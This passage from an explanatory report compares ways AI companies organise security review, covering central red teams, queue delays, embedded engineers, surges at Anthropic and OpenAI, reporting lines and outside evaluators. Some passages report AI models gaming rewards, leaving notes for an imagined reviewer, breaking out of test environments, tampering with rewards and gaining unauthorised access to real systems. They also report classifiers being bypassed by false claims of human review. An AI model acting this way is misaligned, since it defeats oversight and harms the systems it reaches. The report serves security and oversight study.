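A central team also sees many products. If it finds that the email assistant obeys instructions hidden in white text, it can check the company's sales and recruitment assistants for the same fault the following week. The engineers on those products might not hear about the email assistant's fault for months, if at all.

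The benefit of distance from the launch is harder to evaluate. *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes immense pressure on businesses to put new features and speed ahead of security. Daniels and Muneer work at Mandiant, which sells security testing, but the pressure they describe is easy to believe. A tester who hasn't promised anybody a launch date can report a serious fault more comfortably than a colleague who has. How much this protects the tester depends on who they report to.

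### Queues, late requests and unfamiliar products

The price of sharing a team is waiting for it. The simplest mathematical model of a queue gives the average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review:

mean time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of reviews the team could finish in a month if it always had work, and arrivals are the average number of new requests per month. With a capacity of 10 and 8 arrivals, a request takes 1/(10 − 8), or half a month. If arrivals rise by about 19 per cent, to 9.5, the time quadruples to 1/(10 − 9.5), or two months.

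The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the team handles them one at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody gives up and leaves the queue. It also assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few that last several times the average. Arrivals must stay below capacity long enough for the queue to settle. If they reach 10 a month, the queue never settles and the wait keeps growing.

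Most of these rules don't hold for real teams. Requests bunch up before a big product event, which makes waits longer. Waits are shorter when review times vary less, and the last column shows the extreme case, in which every review takes the same time.

| Requests per month (capacity 10) | Mean time, varying reviews | Mean time, identical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 months | 0.3 months |
| 9 | 1 month | 0.55 months |
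| 9.5 | 2 months | 1.05 months |
| 9.9 | 10 months | 5.05 months |

The numbers are therefore not a forecast for any particular company, but both columns rise steeply near full capacity. A team that receives 8 requests a month is idle a fifth of the time and looks overstaffed to managers, but this slack keeps the wait down to two weeks.

Retests quickly use up spare capacity. If a quarter of the 8 monthly requests need a second review as long as the first, the team has 10 reviews a month to do, which is its full capacity, and the queue grows without limit. Outputs that vary between runs also reduce spare capacity, because testers must repeat each attack many times and so finish fewer reviews. If this cuts capacity from 10 reviews a month to 8.5, a request that used to take half a month will take two months.

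Central teams limit the number of requests that reach them mainly by ranking cases by risk. Microsoft's review process receives about 200 generative AI cases a month, while its red team carried out only eight or nine operations a month in 2025. The red team can work at that pace because other people handle most of the cases. The drawback is that many products are manually red teamed only by the people who built them.

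A long queue also encourages product teams to ask late or not at all. Forrester's *How To Build AI Red Teams That Actually Work* describes security teams trying to protect systems that they "didn’t design, didn’t know about, and can’t easily test". This is a general description rather than a measurement, but each part of it follows from having a central team that works by request. The specialists see the email assistant for perhaps two weeks. Unless someone tells them, they do not know that its builders rushed the code that handles attachments, or that the sales department plans to connect it to the customer database next month.

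### Anthropic's overloaded review

Anthropic had the same problem in 2026 when reviewing its training environments. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on tasks and is rewarded when a grader judges that it has done well. An environment is one such task with its tools and grader. If the grader is easy to fool, the model may learn to collect the reward without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Reviewers therefore have to find faulty environments before the model trains on them.

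Anthropic had been improving its checks since Claude Sonnet 3.7, after noticing that model's tendency to cheat only late in training. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how a handful of classifiers grew into an automated review of every environment before and during training. By spring 2026 this was not enough, because Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person also had to decide each case the software flagged, so automating the search had moved part of the queue to human reviewers.

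In February Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began leaving notes for "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to pile up caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Separately, the company found that some training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning as training material, because of misconfigurations in code that had become messy over time. Anthropic tries hard to avoid training on this reasoning because the model might learn to hide it.

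In April Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. In terms of the queue, it cut new arrivals to nearly zero. The central quality and monitoring teams rebuilt the software and the review process, and the people who had built the environments used the time to test and repair them. The reviewers flagged over 10 per cent of the environments in use, for faults that ranged from reward hacking to broken tasks. Every repaired environment had to pass a new certification before it could return to training. (During the same spring, Anthropic temporarily reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.)

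Ten per cent is a lot for a collection that had already been through automated review. The old checks presumably missed some of these faults, while others may have counted as faults only under the new rules. Anthropic does not distinguish between the two.

In some cases under the rebuilt process, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer than necessary. Anthropic does not say how many warnings were wrongly dismissed or blame the dismissals on workload, though a reviewer with a long list and many false alarms has an obvious reason to hurry. The company is making warnings harder to dismiss. It also expects to work more closely with the environments' builders to make the monitors more precise, which suggests that the central reviewers lacked some of the builders' knowledge.

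Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which it could cheat, to see what faulty environments can do. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment is good evidence that such environments can cause serious harm, but weaker evidence about the harm from a few that reviewers missed, because a normal training run would mix them with many sound ones.

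The review also covered only part of the risk. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations. The evaluations ran in an outside company's test environment, which someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Anthropic suspects that remaining faults in training contributed to the models' behaviour, but admits that its earlier work on containment and monitoring had not covered evaluations, especially those run by third parties. Anthropic then paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, and some still needed review by a person at the end of August.

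### Too late and too narrow

Majumdar and colleagues object that AI red teams usually start too late, which faster reviews would not fix. Red teaming began as a way for armies to question their own plans, and Majumdar and colleagues argue that a company loses most of the benefit if it attacks only a finished system. They cite accounts of work at Anthropic and OpenAI as examples of late testing. They also complain that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the software, people and procedures around it.

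They would involve a red team in seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never be allowed to do. During design, it would look at how the parts fit together and whether anyone will be able to monitor them. After the company retires the system, somebody still has to check what happens to the stored data. For the email assistant, the discussion at inception might produce the rule that it must never send a file to an outside address. Engineers can easily build that rule in at the start, but if a tester proposes it a week before launch, they would have to redo finished work.

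The criticism that red teaming is too narrow does not fit the teams described here very well. Majumdar and colleagues support it by citing Bullwinkel and colleagues, who make the same complaint but also say that many of their own operations attack whole systems. The outdated video tool is an example, since the fault had nothing to do with a model. Fabian and Rosenblatt go further and say that the vast majority of AI security problems appear only once a model is part of a product. These are the teams' own descriptions, and a less experienced company may still spend its whole budget on prompting a chatbot.

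The critics have a better case when they say that red teams come in too late, because a red team needs a system to attack. The red teams can reply that other people also examine a product. More than 3,000 Microsoft engineers have attended workshops that teach them to work out likely attacks on agents during design. Microsoft also used repeated rounds of attack and repair while preparing its Phi-3 models for release. NVIDIA plans its assessments around the whole life of a system, from the first discussions to its withdrawal.

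Part of the disagreement is over what to call the early work. Much of what Majumdar and colleagues want at inception and design is what a security team would call design review. It matters little whether the people who do it belong to the red team, as long as someone with the right knowledge takes part. A central team with a two-month queue will struggle to send anyone to the early meetings of every product, when there is nothing to test yet and no launch date to make the request look urgent.

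## Security staff inside engineering teams

A security specialist who works in the product team goes to early meetings without being asked. Few companies can afford one for every team. A cheaper option is to give some of the security work to an ordinary engineer on the team. Another is to have a central group build tools that are secure by default, so that teams need less advice.

### How each arrangement works

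Dana is the embedded security engineer for the email assistant. Either the security department or the product team can pay her salary. If the product team pays, its head can cut the post when money is short and will expect some say in what she does. The head of security officially sets her priorities, but she spends most of her week on the product team's plans because she reviews whatever the team is building.

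A security engineer inside the team building an AI assistant might review a plan to connect it to the customer database and ask which records it needs. When somebody rewrites the model's instructions, she sends the assistant another hundred copies of a test email containing a hidden instruction to see whether the failure rate has changed. She also helps an engineer narrow the mail tool's permissions and answers many small questions that nobody would have sent to a central queue.

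If Dana resigns, the security department can send someone else who knows how to attack and defend software, but the replacement will not know why the builders gave the assistant access to the shared calendar unless Dana wrote it down.

A security champion costs less. Suppose Sam, who wrote the code that handles attachments, agrees to spend half a day a week on security. His salary stays the same, but the product team loses that time for feature work. His manager still sets his priorities, so the central security team can ask for his time but cannot insist on it. In a quiet week, Sam goes through a checklist for a new feature, reviews code changes that affect permissions and passes anything difficult to the specialists. He will probably do none of this in the week before a launch, when it would help most.

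A company with 50 product teams and a champion in each gets 50 half-days a week, the equivalent of five full-time people, without hiring anyone. But when Sam changes teams, the role may disappear, because it was never in anybody's job description. The central team might not notice until its messages go unanswered. A named deputy would help, as would a manager who counts the half-day as part of Sam's job.

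The remaining arrangement relies on tools that are secure by default, meaning a team gets the safe setting if it does nothing. Anthropic now blocks all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, so engineers do not have to remember to cut their jobs off from the internet. The company also automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

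OpenAI has taken a similar approach. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment*, OpenAI's developers use Codex, its coding agent, and other tools to check code changes and repair weaknesses. AI systems also sort almost all security alerts before a human analyst sees them, and models search the company's systems for excessive permissions.

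The company usually pays for such tools from a central budget, and the group that builds them chooses what to build next, ideally based on which faults keep recurring. Its staff work much as other software engineers do, except that they also decide requests for exceptions. If one of them leaves, the tool's defaults still apply, but problems arise later when the company's systems change and nobody updates the tool.

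Default security rules also cannot settle questions that depend on the product. A network rule can keep a training job off the internet, but an email assistant has to send email, and someone who understands the assistant's purpose must decide who it can send email to.

### Evidence from ordinary software

The most widely cited figures on security champions come from the *Building Security In Maturity Model* (BSIMM), a long-running series of reports now published by the software security company Black Duck. Assessors record which of more than a hundred security activities a firm carries out and score it on how many they find. Firms with champions tend to score higher than firms without them.

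This is weak evidence for champions. Running a champions programme itself raises the score, so part of the link is circular. Firms with the money and interest to run one probably also do more about security in other ways. The firms also choose to take part, and the score counts their security activities rather than break-ins.

For the peer-reviewed study *An Analysis of the Role of Situated Learning in Starting a Security Culture in a Software Company* (2021), Tuladhar, Lende and colleagues placed a doctoral student in a software company as an ordinary engineer. Over several months, the team's habits became more secure. The researchers attribute the change largely to people with security knowledge applying it alongside their colleagues to the product they were working on. The explanation is plausible, but the study covers one company with no comparison group, and the observer may also have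 changed the team's habits by working in it.

*Can Security Become a Routine?* (Poller, Kocksch and colleagues, 2017) describes a development group after outside consultants had tested its product, reported what they found and trained the developers. The developers took an interest, but security did not become a lasting part of how the group worked. This single case cannot establish that a permanent security colleague would have done better.

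All this evidence is either correlational or drawn from single cases, and none of it is about AI. A company cannot use it to determine whether champions or embedded engineers will reduce the failure rate of an email assistant.

### Why AI work might need it more

The argument for embedding security staff in AI teams therefore rests on reasoning about how developers build these systems. Much of an assistant's security depends on small choices they make long before testing, such as which mailboxes the software may search and which account it logs in with. If a security specialist takes part in those decisions, agreeing on narrower access may take ten minutes of discussion.

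Mistakes with data are harder to fix afterwards. If a colleague proposes training the model further on customers' emails, Dana can object before the training starts. Once it has finished, deleting the emails does not remove what the model learned from them, and the reliable fix is to train again without them.

A central review can also easily miss the tools that researchers build for their own use. In a Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, three people familiar with OpenAI's practices said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools such as sandboxes, the isolated environments in which researchers test models. They said employees often modified these tools for their work and the company did not always check the changes. OpenAI told Reuters that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. A security engineer embedded in the team would have had a fair chance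 of noticing the changes as people made them, because making them was part of the team's daily work.

Embedding also helps when outputs vary, because somebody has to decide which of Dana's hundred runs count as failures, and some are harder to judge than a price list sent to a stranger. If the assistant sends an invoice to an outside accountant, a tester from a central team might mark the run as a leak. Dana knows that the company uses this accountant and that the assistant is supposed to send invoices there. She will also hear when somebody changes the model or its instructions, which may make her old failure rate out of date.

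The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* suggests that a central group can become "the place where warnings go to be filed rather than acted on". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's reorganisation of its safety work in similar terms, promising "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech.

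Engineers are more likely to hear a warning from security staff who work in their team, but they can still ignore it, and those staff may become less willing to give one.

### Where embedding goes wrong

An embedded security engineer can become isolated. She may be the only person on the team who can judge whether her tests are any good, and she may learn of an attack a month after colleagues elsewhere saw it. The usual remedy is to keep her involved in the security department's routine work. She can spend a day a week with its staff, take a turn on its on-call rota and have another specialist review her more important findings.

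Isolation also leads to duplicated effort. Ten embedded engineers may write ten versions of the same prompt-injection test, and several may report the same fault in a login service that all their products use. OpenAI had the second problem during a security sprint, a short period of intensive work across hundreds of its systems. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* says that 37 per cent of the findings were duplicates, and that the company stopped sending findings to teams until it got better at spotting duplicates. A shared collection of tests and a single list of findings would prevent much of this, if somebody maintains them.

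Standards also diverge between teams. Dana might refuse to accept 2 leaks in 100 runs while her counterpart on the sales assistant accepts 5 in 100, and without a common rule, both decisions are allowed. OpenAI saw something similar when agents graded findings by severity. Their early labels were too broad, and an agent's grade could change with its instructions. The company fixed the wording of its scale and recorded which priority human reviewers expected and why. Although these graders were software, written examples of past decisions should help people too.

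Loyalty to the launch date is harder to deal with. After a year in the team, Dana likes her colleagues, has worked late with them and wants the assistant to succeed. Even if nobody pressures her, she may start to describe a leak as unlikely when she would have called it serious six months earlier.

One remedy is a second reporting line, in which the head of product directs Dana's daily work but the head of security still decides her pay. This works only if the two managers agree in advance how to settle disagreements. Otherwise, Dana ends up carrying messages between them. Another remedy is rotation, in which she moves to a different team after, say, 18 months. A newcomer examines the product without the assumptions Dana has built up, but the company loses some of the knowledge that made embedding worthwhile. Rotation probably makes more sense for products that change slowly.

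Neither remedy helps much if the whole company is in a hurry. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can’t sacrifice velocity for security", The Indian Express reports. He was describing competition between companies, which one company cannot change by rearranging its reporting lines.

### Anthropic's spring reassignment

A company that needs a lot of security work done quickly can temporarily reassign engineers from other teams. Unlike staff in the other arrangements, these engineers are all expected to leave the security work. Until the effort ends, whoever directs it sets the priorities, and the engineers' home teams build fewer features.

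Anthropic placed security staff inside engineering teams on a large scale in 2026. In early April, its security team began directing a company-wide effort to harden defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. Anthropic says its exposure was growing faster than its defences because Claude Mythos Preview was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, employees were using so many autonomous agents that the old ways of controlling access were no longer suitable, and the company was adding infrastructure quickly.

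About 150 product engineers at Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers also rotated out of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model) and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. A central security team can usually only advise other departments, but for a few months Anthropic's could displace their plans.

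Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before its members returned to their previous work, and most teams had done so by early summer. Such criteria guard against borrowed staff drifting back to their old jobs once the sense of emergency fades. Anthropic has not published the criteria, so it is hard to judge how strict they were. A requirement to reduce the number of accounts that can reach the model weights would be weak, since removing one account would meet it. A requirement to justify every remaining account would be much harder to meet.

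Anthropic did not describe the reassignment until 31 August, in a post about incidents it had disclosed in July, but by its account the effort had begun more than three months earlier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reported that the company "is reallocating resources", and ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that it "is seconding" the 150 engineers, so readers of either article could mistake the move for a response to those incidents.

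The spring work therefore deserves some credit for foresight, although it did not cover the outside test environments where the July incidents happened. Anthropic says its internal security did not contribute to those incidents. That may well be true, but if so, the incidents do not show whether the spring work succeeded.

### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI's reassignment came after years of staff complaints. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees had raised security concerns even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to The Indian Express. Employees took these concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

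They complained mainly that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single store, called a monorepo, and anyone with access could read technical details of projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a site for storing code, and on the messaging service Slack. The monorepo's size and disorder may once have discouraged spies, but an AI agent can now search that much material.

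The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), an article from The New York Times, describes how, in early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and copied details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. Executives told staff and the board but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer information and was probably a private individual.

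Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, sent the board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to keep its secrets from foreign governments. He later said that OpenAI had fired him in 2024 for leaking other information and that his dismissal was political. In an article carried by the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, an OpenAI spokesperson said that his concerns had not led to his departure. The company also disputed his description of its security and said that it had dealt with a security breach before he joined.

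OpenAI responded to the wider complaints by saying that it invests heavily in security and has tightened access. Its spokesperson told Reuters that recent actions "show that program doing its job". The company said that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate, tightly controlled stores and that the monorepo does not contain the model weights. SiliconANGLE (2025) supports part of this, reporting that by July 2025 OpenAI had restricted some projects to certain staff, adopted a rule that internal systems could not connect to the internet without approval, and hired a new chief information security officer.

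Both accounts could be true, because access could have been far too broad in 2022 and much narrower by 2025, yet still broader than it should be. An incident from July 2026 supports this reading. Hacktron AI, a security company, said that three of its researchers had used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and had then reached some internal systems, including the monorepo. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to make such attacks less likely. The incident also supports the employees' point that an intruder needs only one account when many accounts can open the same store.

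### OpenAI's August reassignment

The Indian Express, citing one unnamed person, reports that in August 2026 Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development at OpenAI, reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. OpenAI has since given a similar figure. It said on 2 November that 25 per cent of its product engineers had taken part in its previous security sprint, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

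The two descriptions differ slightly. Production engineers usually keep services running, while product engineers build features. Taking part in a sprint may also mean less than a full reassignment. The descriptions probably still refer to the same effort, since it would be odd for a company to move a quarter of two different groups within a few months.

News coverage has mixed the move with a spying case. In October OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room, and on 13 October the US Justice Department announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting it. The Reuters report opens with the device and covers the reassignment later. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite* describes the arrest first and then reports that OpenAI has begun to reorganise its work to reduce the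 risks. The order of events makes it unlikely that the device prompted the move, though a reader could easily conclude that it did.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic begins its company-wide security effort |
| Early summer | Most of Anthropic's teams have met their exit criteria |
| July | OpenAI agents under test break into the AI company Hugging Face; Anthropic discloses its own incidents on the 30th |
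| August | OpenAI reassigns a quarter of its production engineers |
| 31 August | Anthropic publishes its account of the spring reassignment |
| October | OpenAI discloses the recording device; the Justice Department announces an arrest on the 13th |
| 2 November | OpenAI announces plans for another security sprint |

The Hugging Face break-in is a much more likely cause. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman calls it "a watershed moment for cybersecurity" and uses it to introduce OpenAI's own defensive work.

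OpenAI's undated account of a sprint gives more detail, although it does not mention the August reassignment. The company declared an internal "code red" and brought together more than 250 people from security, research and product. They covered over 100 service areas and put the work ahead of everything except critical business operations. Codex wrote all the fixes, and people reviewed the consequential ones.

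OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook* sets out a six-week plan for companies that want to copy the method. Leaders stop lower-priority projects, name an executive sponsor and a delivery lead, and hold a weekly review to clear obstacles. Engineers fix the most urgent weaknesses from the first week, while others list the company's systems and their owners. Relying on leaders' authority is sensible, because a product manager is unlikely to give up engineers for six weeks at the request of a peer.

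### What a surge can and cannot fix

A surge suits work that has waited for years because it was never anyone's most urgent task. Anthropic used its spring effort to reduce the number of people and programs with permanent access to model weights or customer data. It also retired old infrastructure settings and shared internal services, and made its services verify each other's identity before they communicate. Jobs like these are tedious and often involve several teams, but extra people help, and a company can specify the end state and check whether it has reached it. OpenAI closed 53 urgent or high-priority issues on the first day of its sprint.

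The results have to be maintained. Suppose the company with the email assistant cuts the number of accounts that can open its mail store from 200 to 40. Product teams then add ten a month, each for a good reason, and nobody removes any. After 16 months the number is back at 200. To keep it down, the company needs either someone whose job includes refusing requests for access, or access that expires by default unless the holder renews it.

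Finding the team responsible for a fault can be difficult. Early in its sprint, OpenAI relied on people to do this. After it gave its agents records of services and their owners, teams accepted 90.6 per cent of the assignments. That is a good rate for a large company, but it would still leave about 94 of every thousand faults without a team willing to take them. The playbook therefore tells companies to keep updating the list of owners after the first weeks.

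Someone also needs to be responsible for repairs. OpenAI found that some repairs engineers had merged into the code were not running on its machines. During a surge, somebody can follow up on each one. Once the borrowed engineers have left, a fault may be listed as "fixed" while the old version is still in use.

OpenAI is planning its next sprint but has given no start date. Researchers from the security company Cathedral Systems will join OpenAI's staff in using its models to attack its defences, and OpenAI will pay up to $172,000 for exceptional reports from the public. Repeated sprints may be a good way to find new weaknesses as models improve, but they would be a poor substitute for owners, because a permission granted the week after one sprint could go unexamined until the next.

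The reassigned engineers could become security champions when they return to their product teams. After three months of removing old permissions, they would be better at the role than most volunteers and would know whom to call, though their managers would still have to give them the half-day.

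## Reporting lines and the power to stop a release

Sam's half-day depends on his manager, and what happens to Dana's findings depends on her manager, the head of security. If the head of product thinks 2 leaks in 100 runs is low enough and the head of security disagrees, the first manager above both departments usually decides.

If the chief executive is the only manager that security and product share, the chief executive has to hear about the leak. If the company moves the head of security under the head of product, Dana keeps the same tests and colleagues, but the head of product can settle the dispute without telling anyone higher up.

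Settling disputes lower down is quicker, and a chief executive who has to rule on every leak in every product will probably not study any of them closely. Independence also depends on more than the reporting line. If the head of product chooses what Dana may test, or decides who gets a copy of her report, she has little independence, whoever her manager is.

### Builders, overseers and auditors

Banks and other large companies often describe these relationships with the three lines model. The Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body, promoted it in 2013 as the "three lines of defence" and revised it in 2020.

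- The first line is the people who build and run a product. They own its risks, because their decisions create them.
- The second line is specialists in risk, compliance or security, who set standards, advise the builders and challenge them.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else does what the company's rules require. Auditors answer to the board, so an executive can't quietly drop what they find.

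For the email assistant, the product team is the first line and the central security team is the second. An internal auditor would ask whether Dana ran the tests the rules require, who accepted the two leaks, and whether that person had the authority to accept them. She would not send the assistant emails with hidden text herself.

Dana is hard to classify as a builder or an overseer because she narrows the mail tool's permissions and then tests her own work. Once a company notices this problem, it can have another specialist test whatever she helped to design.

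The model also does not specify who may stop a release. Overseers can challenge a decision, but the builders' managers normally accept the risk unless the company has given the overseers a veto.

### Evidence from other fields

Some of the best evidence on independence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it is hard to tell how much of the effect came from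 the random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements.

The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 reached a similar view. It found that NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for funding, and recommended a separate technical authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for schedule or cost.

Evidence from banks is mixed. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) found that US banks with stronger risk departments before the 2008 crisis had fewer bad loans during it. The study judged strength partly by the chief risk officer's rank and pay. A cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and lend carefully, so the stronger departments may not have caused the difference. But many banks that got into trouble had all three lines of defence. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded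 in 2013 that the system had created a "wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had blurred, and that risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

Independence seems to help much more when it changes who picks and pays the checker than when it only makes the checker a separate unit on the organisation chart.

### OpenAI's safety teams

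OpenAI reorganised its safety work in July 2026 and, by one account, again later that month. This example concerns its safety teams, not its security team.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), which relays a report by Wired, describes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, would take on a larger role as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain temporarily took over his post, reporting to Glaese.

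Chen argued that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety needed "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". This is a good argument for involving safety staff early, and it is much the same as the argument for putting Dana in the product team. But helping to shape a launch decision is different from having the power to stop the launch, which Chen did not promise.

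Critics worry about who settles disagreements. If Jain thinks a model is too dangerous to release, she has to raise it with a manager who is also responsible for research, and that manager can decide before anyone more senior hears of it. Glaese may well be sympathetic, since she came from alignment work, but that helps only while she has the job.

It is less clear how much independence OpenAI gave up. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, this was the second time in under two years that the company had placed safety under a research lead. If so, the July change was less of a break than it looked.

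The complaint about OpenAI's priorities predates the reorganisation. Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* reports that Jan Leike, who helped to found an earlier safety team, resigned in 2024 saying that safety had taken second place to attractive products. California made a similar allegation when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described a culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit presents only California's side, and neither complaint establishes that reporting lines caused the alleged problem.

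### The Preparedness team

The second change concerns the Preparedness team, which assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes and worked out how to contain the danger. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and a day later added OpenAI's denial, in which a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all of whom reported to Jain. It gave the same statement to ETV Bharat, which published it in *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026).

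The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams now look after subjects such as biological and cyber risk, but disagree over whether these people still make up a team. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Adnkronos, citing that report, says Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness since February, would stay at OpenAI and concentrate on AI systems that improve themselves. His move fits either account, because OpenAI's statement lists self-improvement as one subject among several.

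It matters more who assesses the subjects together. A model might be moderately good at both breaking into computers and biology, so that each specialist finds it acceptable but the combination worries someone who looks at both. The Next Web's article argued that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI in effect replied that Jain does. That is plausible, but she has to assemble it from the work of several teams, and she still reports to Glaese.

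Most of this applies to security too. A company that replaced its central security team with a specialist in each product team would also lose its view across products. Moving the head of security under the head of product would raise the same worry as Glaese's appointment.

The comparison is also weaker because a security engineer can often end an argument by stealing the file in front of colleagues, while a safety team's warning about a catastrophe is a forecast. Forecasts are easier to dismiss, so safety staff probably depend more on their standing in the company. Dana's 2 in 100 falls somewhere between the two, because she can show that the leak is real, but colleagues can still argue about whether it matters.

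### Who decides, who can object and who is told

The large AI companies publish frameworks that describe how they make decisions about their most capable models. They revise these frameworks often, so offices and titles may have changed since the versions described here.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends what to do about a dangerous capability. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the decision. The board can reverse it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee can ask to see how the company reached it.

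Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision on whether to release a model jointly to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy. They then had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously.

Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, councils such as its AGI Safety Council approve the company's response when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. The company also aims to tell governments if a model poses a serious risk to the public that the company has not managed to reduce.

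Under Microsoft's framework of the same month, the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates approve deployment. Staff can raise concerns anonymously and are protected from retaliation. Microsoft also mentions internal audit and board oversight, so its framework comes closest to the three lines.

In each case, people near the top of the company decide whether to release, and testers have at most a right to be heard. A specialist who disagrees needs to know that somebody else will learn of the disagreement, and the documents differ most on this point. OpenAI's board can overturn a decision, while the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy relied more on informing people.

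Anthropic has since extended that approach to its longer-term goals. It publishes its goals for security, safeguards and other areas in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, and shares an unredacted version with all full-time employees, the board and the Trust. Much of this work needs people in different departments to cooperate "across reporting lines", and the company hopes public deadlines will get them to do so.

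The roadmap also records changes. In May 2026, Anthropic moved the deadline for an experimental security project from 15 May to 30 September so that staff could work on more general improvements first. An employee who disagreed would at least have known about the change. But a roadmap covers goals for the year, so it doesn't help Dana, who needs an answer about one launch.

### Evaluators from outside the company

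Outside evaluators can object to a release without risking a promotion. Outsiders were testing AI companies' systems well before the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving government testers early versions of its safeguards, models with no protection, and the scores its classifiers produced during an attack. The testers found that they could get text past the classifiers by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed it. They also developed a disguised attack that led Anthropic to rebuild part of the system instead of patching it. According to Anthropic, deeper access improved the testing.

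Anthropic chose what to say about those tests, but METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, has published its own conclusions. After reviewing a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR considered a survey of staff about their use of the model weak evidence because the sample was small and because of how the questions were worded. An employee could have made the same criticisms in a meeting, but customers and governments would probably never have heard them.

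After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back, for six days in all. A longer stay would have helped. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

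In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". But Reuters reported in October that in negotiations both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* adds that Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks.

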